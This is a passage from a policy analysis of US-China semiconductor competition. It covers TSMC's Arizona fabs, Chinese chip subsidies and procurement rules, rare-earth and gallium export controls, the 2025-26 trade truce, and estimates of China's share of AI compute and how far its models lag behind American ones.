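| First | 4 nm | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
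| Third | 2 nm and newer | Equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nm and newer | Early construction | No firm date |
| Fifth | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December | No date |

TSMC doesn't publish the output of its first Arizona fab. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If each chip were the size of a typical phone processor, about 110 square millimetres, and 90% of them worked, Apple's order would take about 16,000 wafers a month. TSMC originally planned for 20,000 a month at the site. The fab also makes Blackwell dies for Nvidia, so either many of Apple's chips are smaller than this or the fab makes more wafers than TSMC planned.

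TSMC's process nodes in Arizona are well behind those in Taiwan. The company began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before it expects to make them in Phoenix. It has made 2 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2025.

### How much leading-edge capacity will be in the United States by 2030

A reasonable estimate of the future US share of leading-edge logic chip production is about a fifth, counting only wafers. In 2024 the Commerce Department set a goal of making 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips in the United States by 2030, up from almost none in 2022. The American chipmakers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, and Boston Consulting Group projected a US share of 28% by 2032, counting all logic chips below 10 nm. TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below will eventually be in Arizona.

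TSMC's building plans make a much higher share unlikely. On its October 2026 earnings call, transcribed by Wallstreetcn, Wei said the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Even if all the overseas plants were in Arizona, they would make up less than a third of the total. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible.

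None of these percentages includes packaging. As Stratechery notes, TSMC has to send its Arizona chips back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported in January that two Arizona packaging plants would open by 2028. But by April TSMC had only begun the initial stages of building the first one, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026), and in December it still gave no date for output. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to open an Arizona plant in early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but Nvidia designed its current chips around TSMC's method. So for the next year or more, the die in an Nvidia AI chip "made in America" will have to go to Taiwan for packaging and then be shipped back.

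### China's chip fund and local subsidies

Beijing began by buying stakes in chip companies through its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The fund's money comes from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies.

| Round | Year | Capital | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | Fabs, including those of SMIC and the memory maker YMTC |
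| Second | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | More fabs, with some equipment and materials |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Equipment, materials and other weak links |

The three rounds total 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. This is more than twice the CHIPS Act's manufacturing grants, but the two aren't directly comparable because the fund expects to own assets of value afterwards, and its third round can run for 15 years. Neither total includes tax relief. In China, a fab that makes chips at 28 nm or below can be exempt from corporate income tax for ten years.

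Chinese city and provincial governments also provide land, loans and equity. Shenzhen has backed a group of fabs and toolmakers linked to Huawei. Local governments have also funded large projects that failed. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, planned to spend 128 billion yuan on an advanced fab and hired a former TSMC executive to run it, but collapsed without making a chip. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several managers of the national Big Fund.

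A newer kind of local subsidy goes to the data centres that use the chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres, but only if they used Chinese chips. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, enough Huawei chips to match one Blackwell rack use about $177,000 of electricity a year, compared with $69,000 for the rack. Halving the bill for the Huawei chips, to about $88,000, removes more than 80% of the difference.

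### How Beijing steers buyers

Chinese chipmakers that want to add capacity must show that at least half of the new equipment will be Chinese, Reuters reported in December 2025. The rule is unpublished, and officials enforce it when they decide whether to approve a project. They relax it for advanced production lines, which need some machines that China doesn't make yet. The rule brings toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC more sales and, more importantly, experience in working factories. But a fab that has to use a worse machine will probably get a lower yield, at least at first.

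Chinese officials have discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. In September the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. By November, according to Reuters, new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. In 2026 China also limited H200 imports.

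Sales of Chinese chips rose quickly over this period. The research firm IDC estimated that Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025 (1.65 million chips), up from about 30% (820,000) the year before. Huawei's rival Cambricon increased its revenue roughly tenfold. Beijing's policies were not the only cause, since Washington stopped sales of the H20 for part of 2025.

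By 2026, Huawei was already selling all the chips it could make, so Beijing could no longer increase sales of Chinese chips much by discouraging Nvidia purchases. The policy could still raise prices, and Huawei's 60% increase for the Ascend 950DT is consistent with that. It also assures investors that a new Chinese fab or memory plant will have customers even if Washington allows sales of better chips again. In the meantime, Chinese AI developers pay more for slower chips.

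### Cost, speed and staff

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. On a 4 nm wafer at $18,500, the premium is roughly $900 to $3,700. If one wafer provides enough good dies for 24 B200s, that adds at most about $150 a chip, less than 1% of what buyers pay. Makers of cheap phones might object to the premium, but Nvidia can easily afford it.

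The cost is more noticeable for TSMC. It expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in the coming years. The margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Still, Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first Arizona fab is contributing to profits. China pays a much higher premium. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for wafers at 7 nm and 5 nm, and that fewer of the dies on each wafer worked.

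Arizona is further behind on speed. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* says the first fab took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two in Taiwan. The five-year figure appears to count from the announcement in May 2020, since TSMC broke ground in 2021 and began production about three and a half years later. The second fab is taking longer. TSMC had started building it by December 2022 and planned to begin production in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). Although TSMC has since brought a later target of 2028 forward, the fab is still at least half a year behind the original plan. In Taiwan, by contrast, TSMC decided in 2026 to add another 3 nm fab in Tainan and expects volume production in the first half of 2028. A plant it has proposed for Texas would not start until 2031, according to *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*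 (Downing, 2026).

China builds chip fabs faster than the United States. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that in the 2010s a new fab took about 675 days from the start of construction to production in China, compared with 920 in the United States and 640 in Taiwan. But that comparison included many fabs for older chips, which are easier to equip. A Chinese company can quickly finish the building for an advanced fab and still lack the machines it needs.

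A shortage of skilled workers delayed TSMC's first Arizona fab. In 2023 the company said it couldn't find enough people who knew how to install its equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan over the objections of local unions. It seems to have solved the problem at that fab, where yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. But TSMC expects the first three fabs to employ 6,000 people and the whole site 18,000, so it will have to keep hiring and training for years. China has plenty of engineering graduates but fewer people who have worked on the most advanced processes.

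### Whether the new fabs will come in time

A fab that a government subsidises in 2026 will make few chips before 2029. Wei said in January that building one takes two to three years, so TSMC's capital spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028 and 2029.

This delay is the basis of an argument that subsidising fabs is largely pointless. If AI powerful enough to transform an economy or a war arrives by about 2028, it will run on chips from fabs that already exist or are nearly finished, so new subsidies will come too late. If AI develops slowly, the argument goes, it won't matter much who makes the chips, because they will tend to go wherever they earn the most and models will spread to users everywhere. Countries that built industries with oil gained more than those that only pumped it, so on this view a government would do better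 to provide cheap electricity and help companies adopt AI.

The argument is hard to rebut for very short timelines. Of the new Arizona fabs, only the second is due to start by the end of 2027, and its first wafers will still need packaging. Export controls work much faster, because a chip that a Chinese lab can't buy this year won't be in its data centre next year.

But powerful AI might also arrive in the early 2030s, when fabs begun now would be running. Because AI chips lose their value quickly, most of the useful compute of 2032 will come from chips that haven't been made yet. The comparison with oil is also weak, because few companies can make advanced chips and governments have already kept large numbers of them from being sold to the highest bidder. A country with fewer chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer users, even if it is good at using AI.

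China has a strong reason to build fabs, because chips made at home are the only ones Washington can't directly cut off. Control over chip sales is a weaker reason for the United States to build them, because it already controls sales of chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. The best reason to build in Arizona is to insure against losing Taiwan's fabs in a blockade or war. Stratechery points out that it is hard to get companies to pay for insurance against a crisis that may never happen, which is an argument for governments to pay instead.

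By a rough calculation, making chips in America as insurance against a war over Taiwan costs about $15 billion a year. TSMC's revenue in 2026 should be about $176 billion, so a loss of three to four points of margin is around $6 billion a year. If the company spends $25 billion a year on American plants that qualify for the tax credit, the Treasury gives up another $9 billion. Bloomberg Economics has estimated the cost of a war over Taiwan at $10 trillion. If American fabs reduced that by 5%, or $500 billion, the $15 billion would be worth paying at any chance of war above 3% a year. If they reduced it by 10%, the break-even chance would be 1.5%.

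The 5% is a guess, and it would be too high for a war in 2027. Arizona would then have one or two working fabs but little capacity to package the AI chips they make, and its engineers would still depend on TSMC's research staff in Taiwan. For now, spending on packaging plants would probably do more to protect against a war than spending the same amount on another fab.

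## How China uses minerals and market access as leverage

A chip factory in Arizona still depends on materials from China. China produces nearly all of the world's new gallium and refines about 90% of its rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and coatings. Since 2023 Beijing has restricted exports of these materials, often within days of a new American or allied control. It has also limited some American companies' access to Chinese customers. In late October 2025 the two governments agreed to a truce that lasts until 10 January 2027, and in November they suspended some of their newest export controls.

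### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how ordinary trade can become a means of coercion. Networks that carry money, data or goods tend to grow around a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also use the hub to learn who deals with whom, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every cell.

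To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a government needs laws and agencies that can compel the companies there to act. The United States and its allies could cut a country's banks off from the main system for financial messages. American agencies could collect a great deal of information from internet companies, but no American institution had the power to cut a country off from the internet.

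China dominated rare earths for decades before it had a comparable legal system for using them as leverage. Its Export Control Law took effect only in December 2020. Exporters of controlled minerals must now tell the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) who will use them and for what, so the ministry also learns which foreign factories depend on which Chinese suppliers.

Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, argues that a country needs a near monopoly, not just the largest market share, to control a chokepoint. Even a near monopoly may not last. Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman were arguing against, expected lopsided networks to even out as other suppliers filled the gaps. Threatened buyers have good reason to speed this up. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* makes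 this case about China, noting that BMW and Renault already sell electric cars with no rare earths in their motors.

### What chipmakers need from China

The machines that make an AI chip and the equipment around the chip contain these materials, but the chip's silicon contains almost none of them.

| Material | China's share | Use in chipmaking and data centres | Likely time for a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
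| Gallium | 99% of primary low-purity output | Power and radio chips, lasers for optical links | Two to four years at an existing alumina or zinc plant |
| Germanium | Largest producer, but no reliable figure | Optical fibre, layers in the newest transistors | Similar, at a zinc smelter |
| Rare earths | 69% of mining, about 90% of refining | Magnets in chipmaking machines, protective coatings, polishing | Several years for a refinery, often more than ten for a mine |

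Gallium is not scarce. Bauxite contains about 50 grams a tonne, and refineries can recover some of it while turning the ore into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that China produced 900,000 kilograms in 2025, while Japan and Russia produced 9,000 between them. The United States used only 19,000 kilograms, about a fifth of what idle plants in countries such as Germany and Kazakhstan could make. Most of those plants closed years ago because they could not compete, and if they reopened, China could flood the market with another 700,000 kilograms from its own unused capacity.

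New projects are under way in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The Greek company Metlen announced its project in January 2025 and aimed to reach full production of 50,000 kilograms a year by 2028, which alone would exceed American demand.

Germanium is more closely connected to advanced logic chips. To make transistors for 2 nm processes, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon. This takes tiny quantities of germanium, much less than fibre and infrared optics use.

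Rare earths are harder to replace. Strong magnets move the wafers inside lithography machines, and yttrium oxide coatings protect etching machines from their own plasma. Refining is the main difficulty, because the 17 metals are chemically similar and take many steps to separate. China banned exports of its processing technology in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It has the most control over the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) reports that American companies produced small amounts of these in 2025, but none at a sustained commercial scale.

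Japan's experience suggests that diversification is slow. China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and Japan responded by financing the Australian producer Lynas. More than a decade later, China still supplied about 60% of Japan's rare earths, down from about 90%.

### From licences to a ban

In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its export limits on DUV machines, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Chinese gallium prices rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. According to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), every export needed a committed end use, which made it hard for foreign buyers to rebuild their stocks.

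On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China and added many Chinese companies to the Entity List. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, to the United States. It also imposed stricter checks on graphite exports and banned exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to the American military.

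Gallium kept reaching the United States despite the ban. American imports more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, though the average price rose by about 30%. Japan and Russia could not have supplied that much new metal, so the imports must have included recycled gallium, older stocks or Chinese gallium that had passed through other countries. China had the same problem with gallium that Washington has with chips, because goods sold legally to other countries can be resold.

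The ban had more effect on germanium. In *Germanium*, Tolcin (2026) estimates that American imports of the metal fell by 67% in 2025, while the European price roughly doubled to $4,100 a kilogram. American buyers made up part of the loss with germanium dioxide, mostly from Belgium and Canada. Combined imports of the two forms fell by about a quarter.

### Controls that reached every country

In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, to any country. This made it much harder for American buyers to get supplies through Japan or Germany. Within weeks, shortages threatened car factories in the United States and Europe, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week.

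Washington retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, after talks in which Beijing promised to speed up rare-earth licences. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman wrote that the United States was learning what it was like to be the target of this kind of economic pressure.

The dispute resumed on 29 September, when BIS introduced its affiliates rule. Until then, a Chinese company on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule automatically restricted any company in which listed companies held a combined stake of at least 50%. If one listed company owned 30% of a factory and another owned 20%, selling those goods to the factory now required a licence.

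China's response on 9 October went much further than its earlier controls, extending licensing to five more rare earths and claiming authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. MOFCOM would review applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below. It would generally refuse exports to companies on its own control lists and to their majority-owned affiliates. Beijing had copied both the US foreign direct product rule and the new American treatment of subsidiaries.

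### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes more than 100 billion simple chips a year, many of which cost a few cents and go into cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule applied to Nexperia. On 30 September, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. A Dutch court then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

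The Dutch government said it acted because of serious management failings and the risk that technology would leave Europe. It denied that Washington had pushed it to act, but court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted an exemption.

On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but packaged about 70% of its chips in China, so neither half could easily supply customers alone. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico, and other carmakers warned of stoppages. China began granting exemptions for civilian use in early November, after the truce, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The Dutch and Chinese halves continued to fight over wafer supplies and control of the company.

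The Netherlands suffered heavily in a dispute in which it was not the main opponent. The United States issued the affiliates rule, China imposed the export ban, and German and Japanese carmakers bore much of the damage. The case also shows that leverage need not involve advanced technology. China has leverage over carmakers even without a monopoly on packaging cheap chips, because they need months to test and approve a replacement part.

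### What the truce suspended

Trump and Xi reached their agreement in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. China suspended its October rare-earth rules and the December 2024 mineral ban, and promised to buy soybeans and act against the trade in fentanyl ingredients.

BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that suspending the affiliates rule would reduce licence applications by 245 in a year. This figure understates the rule's effect, because many companies would have dropped a customer instead of applying, and all of them would have had to investigate who owned their customers.

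The affiliates rule was due to return automatically in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept it on hold until 10 January 2027. The two governments had extended their truce to the same date in September.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
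| China's October 2025 rare-earth rules | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |
| US limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines | In force |

Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, reports that China's April controls stayed in place and that only selected exporters received general licences, which cover many shipments at once. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) had been too optimistic when it wrote that China's agreement to issue these licences "effectively removes" controls dating back to 2023. In September 2026, American officials were complaining that rare-earth deliveries had fallen short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit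 with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). A licensing system allows this kind of quiet pressure because MOFCOM can slow its approvals without announcing anything, and a buyer can't easily tell whether a delay is political or bureaucratic.

### Access to Chinese customers

Restricting access to a large home market is an older form of pressure than weaponised interdependence. Its strength depends on how much the country buys, so it can work even where China has no special position in the supply chain.

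In May 2023 China barred operators of important infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. In April 2025 it put 11 American companies on its unreliable entity list, which bars them from trading with China or making new investments there. It also banned dual-use exports to 16 other American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) says that China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of the measures against the 11 companies by two months from 10 November 2026. The ministry did the same for the export ban on the 16 organisations. Chinese companies can apply for permission to deal with listed companies, so Beijing can make exceptions where it needs the goods.

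This pressure works better on farmers and aircraft makers than on AI chip designers. Nvidia already earns very little in China, so Beijing has few Nvidia sales left to threaten. Soybeans and aircraft matter more to Trump, who has promised voters larger exports of both. China can also reward Washington with orders, as it did in November 2026.

### The weeks after 16 November 2026

BIS's rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad severely tested the truce. The day after BIS filed it, a MOFCOM spokesperson said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that China would "take countermeasures" if Washington insisted on going its own way. The spokesperson did not say what the countermeasures would be or when China would take them.

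The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi for an hour in Shenzhen. They had already met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting at which Trump asked China to buy more from American farmers. The two leaders also held talks with Russian president Vladimir Putin that day. *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that those talks produced a declaration on global security but nothing new on tariffs, rare earths or technology.

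Beijing could then have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the 2024 mineral ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November MOFCOM extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing aircraft, the largest from a Chinese airline since 2017.

On 25 November Washington proposed new tariffs on 14 economies over what it called excess manufacturing capacity, with a rate of 20% for China. The US Supreme Court had struck down most of Trump's earlier tariffs in February, and Chinese experts quoted in Ma's *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries’ leaders* (2026) saw the proposal as an attempt to regain bargaining power. Both governments were still protecting parts of the deal. MOFCOM again reserved the right to respond, but it also pointed out that Washington had exempted goods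 covered by a $30 billion tariff-cutting arrangement from September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

### Why Beijing held back

One explanation is that Beijing trusts Trump more than the officials around him. Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM, said that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided. This fits the chip rule's unusual origin in the Treasury and the National Security Council. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Trump's support for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia had reassured Beijing that the president still favoured selling chips to China. He also thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return and announced it a few days early to send Trump a message.

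In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Zhao Minghao of Fudan University disagreed that China was rewarding anyone. He said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure went further. According to the same article, Xi also has good domestic reasons to avoid a trade war, because he faces a Communist Party congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials.

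Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund read less into the decision. She told Voice of America, in a report that Alaska Native News republished as *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), that China had extended a suspension without dismantling its export controls, and that the suspension's new end date roughly matched the end of the truce. If the truce lapses on 10 January, the mineral ban will stay suspended for another 17 days unless MOFCOM acts.

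The ban's weak record gave China another reason not to restore it. Doing so would have endangered the truce to stop direct gallium sales that American buyers had managed without in 2025. China has more leverage from its licensing of heavy rare earths, which it never suspended, so the extension is weak evidence of whether Beijing would retaliate in a worse dispute. Zhao's view fits the evidence best, because China gave up almost nothing by waiting and kept its most effective controls.

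### What each side would lose first

The United States and China have each made the other withdraw a recent measure, but neither has forced the other to abandon its core controls. In 2025, China's rare-earth controls helped push Washington into lifting the software restrictions and suspending the affiliates rule, which some people take as evidence that China has the stronger hand. But Washington gave up only its newest measures. It kept the main limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines, and a year later it added the rule on rented chips without provoking a mineral cut-off. China also kept its April licences.

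If China stopped all rare-earth exports, carmakers would probably suffer first, as they did in 2025, within weeks or a few months. Arms makers would also be in trouble, since they need heat-resistant magnets and already face a Chinese ban. Chip factories use small quantities and could run for a while on stocks, but they would eventually lack replacement parts and coatings. New lithography machines would arrive late. AI data centres already running would hardly be affected at first.

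If Washington cut China off as completely as it could, Chinese AI companies would first lose the chips they rent abroad, because an operator can end a customer's access in a day. The Institute for Progress estimates cited earlier imply that rented chips made up about 1 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents available to China in October 2026. SMIC would then have trouble getting parts and service for its foreign machines, and its yields would fall. The chips already in China would keep working, though they would fall further behind every year.

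China therefore has an advantage in a short crisis. Closed car factories put pressure on an American president within weeks, while a shortage of compute does damage over years and is less visible to the public. The United States has the advantage in a long contest, because a gallium plant is far easier to build than an EUV machine. At the average 2025 import price, all the gallium the United States uses in a year would cost about $11 million, about as much as three racks of Blackwell chips.

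Washington will have this long-term advantage only if it keeps paying for alternatives when Chinese supplies are cheap. After China's 2010 export cuts, the American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, then went bankrupt in 2015 when prices fell. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed for ten years that the mine's current owner, MP Materials, would receive at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient of magnets. The average market price that year was $69. In February 2026 Trump announced Project Vault, a mineral stockpile with about $12 billion in funding. A stockpile could supply factories during a cut-off of several months, but companies would have to fill it largely with materials from China, under licences that China controls.

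## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

The mineral shortages of 2025 were one consequence for the US of keeping advanced chips from China. The benefits are harder to judge. The controls may have left Chinese companies with less compute, which may or may not have held back Chinese models much. They may also have sped up the growth of China's chip industry, which Washington was trying to hold back, by pushing Chinese customers to buy at home.

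The controls' effect on compute is the difference between the chips Chinese companies have and those they would have bought on an open market. If a lack of compute limits Chinese models, they should fall further behind American ones as the compute gap widens. If the controls helped China's chipmakers, their output should have grown faster since 2022 than Beijing's earlier plans and subsidies would explain.

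### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The estimate uses customs records and data on domestic production, so it includes chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts compute by owner rather than location, and found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. Their share had been falling and was smaller than that of any one of the biggest American cloud companies.

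The 5% figure represents about 1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then and excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling raises the share to about 8%, so the two methods give nearly the same result. Neither method counts the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, which would add a few percentage points.

Some published figures make the gap look much smaller because they count chips or general computing capacity instead of AI computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, forecast 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, a lead of about three to one. But 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s or a similar model for the Chinese market. An H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so 1.9 million of them come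 to roughly 285,000 H100-equivalents. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) cites Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gives China 21% and the United States 46% of computing capacity in general, not of AI chips.

The controls explain only part of the gap, because Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Beijing has added to the chip shortage by holding back H200s that Washington had approved.

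Still, the controls clearly limit China's supply of chips. Chinese buyers would not pay five or six times the American price for a B300 server if Nvidia could ship them one. In 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other countries affected by that year's rules had been bringing in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. China's share would have fallen even without the controls, because American spending has grown so fast since then. Epoch AI estimates that China has 10% of the world's AI compute. Without the controls it might have kept 15–20%, which would be one and a half to two times as much. That range is a guess, but there is little doubt that China would have more compute.

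CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because a country far behind overall can still train a leading model if it gives one lab enough chips. CSIS thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, at about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as they grew to 300,000–500,000. There is little public sign of this so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger may not be China's biggest cluster, though, and CSIS expects Beijing to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses.

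### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones on most measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with proprietary ones. It measures an open model's lag as the time from the first day that a proprietary model scoring at least as high was publicly available to the day the open model's weights were released. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

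Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the top-scoring open-weight model on 3 December 2026. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on 23 October, before releasing the weights, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Measured to that date, the lag was 52 days.

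| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the first day of paid access | 52 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the release of its weights (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026, average (Epoch AI) | 4 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, which uses its own index of model ability. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a longer lag. Open models were 4–6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions but 8–10 months behind on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, since developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen.

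None of these studies compares China with the United States directly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, observes that Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models proprietary, so China's true lag may be shorter than the open-weight lag. American labs also have unreleased models, which would make China's lag longer. The measured gap also depends on the index. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on a different Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53.

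The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in days stays the same. On Raschka's index, the best proprietary score rose by about 14 points in the 12 weeks before Fable 5.1 and by about 31 in the 13 weeks after it. If points are comparable along the scale, a three-month lag in December left Moonshot about twice as far behind in ability as a three-month lag had in the summer.

### Why the lag has stayed short

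By Raschka's figures, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The lag shrank even though China's share of compute fell during at least part of that time, which suggests that compute alone does not determine the lag. However, *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, so the trend is in some dispute.

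Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". According to City Journal, DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips delayed its model.

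These statements are believable, though a lab that is behind may want to blame its chips, and Chinese companies would gain if Washington relaxed the rules. They also fit the short lag, because the controls have taken years to have their full effect. Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* summarises Dario Amodei's view that DeepSeek's early success relied on tens of thousands of advanced chips it had obtained before the rules tightened. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed, until late 2023. Huawei was still getting dies from TSMC in 2024. Chinese companies later turned to smuggled and rented chips. The lag therefore shows how Chinese labs coped with leaky controls, and is only weak evidence of how they would cope with strict ones.

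Chinese labs have also learned to do more with each chip. In a standard language model, each token attends to every earlier token, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 100,000 tokens involves about 5 billion pairs of tokens. DeepSeek's sparse attention, introduced in 2025, uses a quick first pass to pick out about 2,000 earlier tokens for each new one. That leaves about 200 million pairs for the main attention step, a twenty-fifth as many. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee that limited access to compute and capital was one reason for China's emphasis on efficiency.

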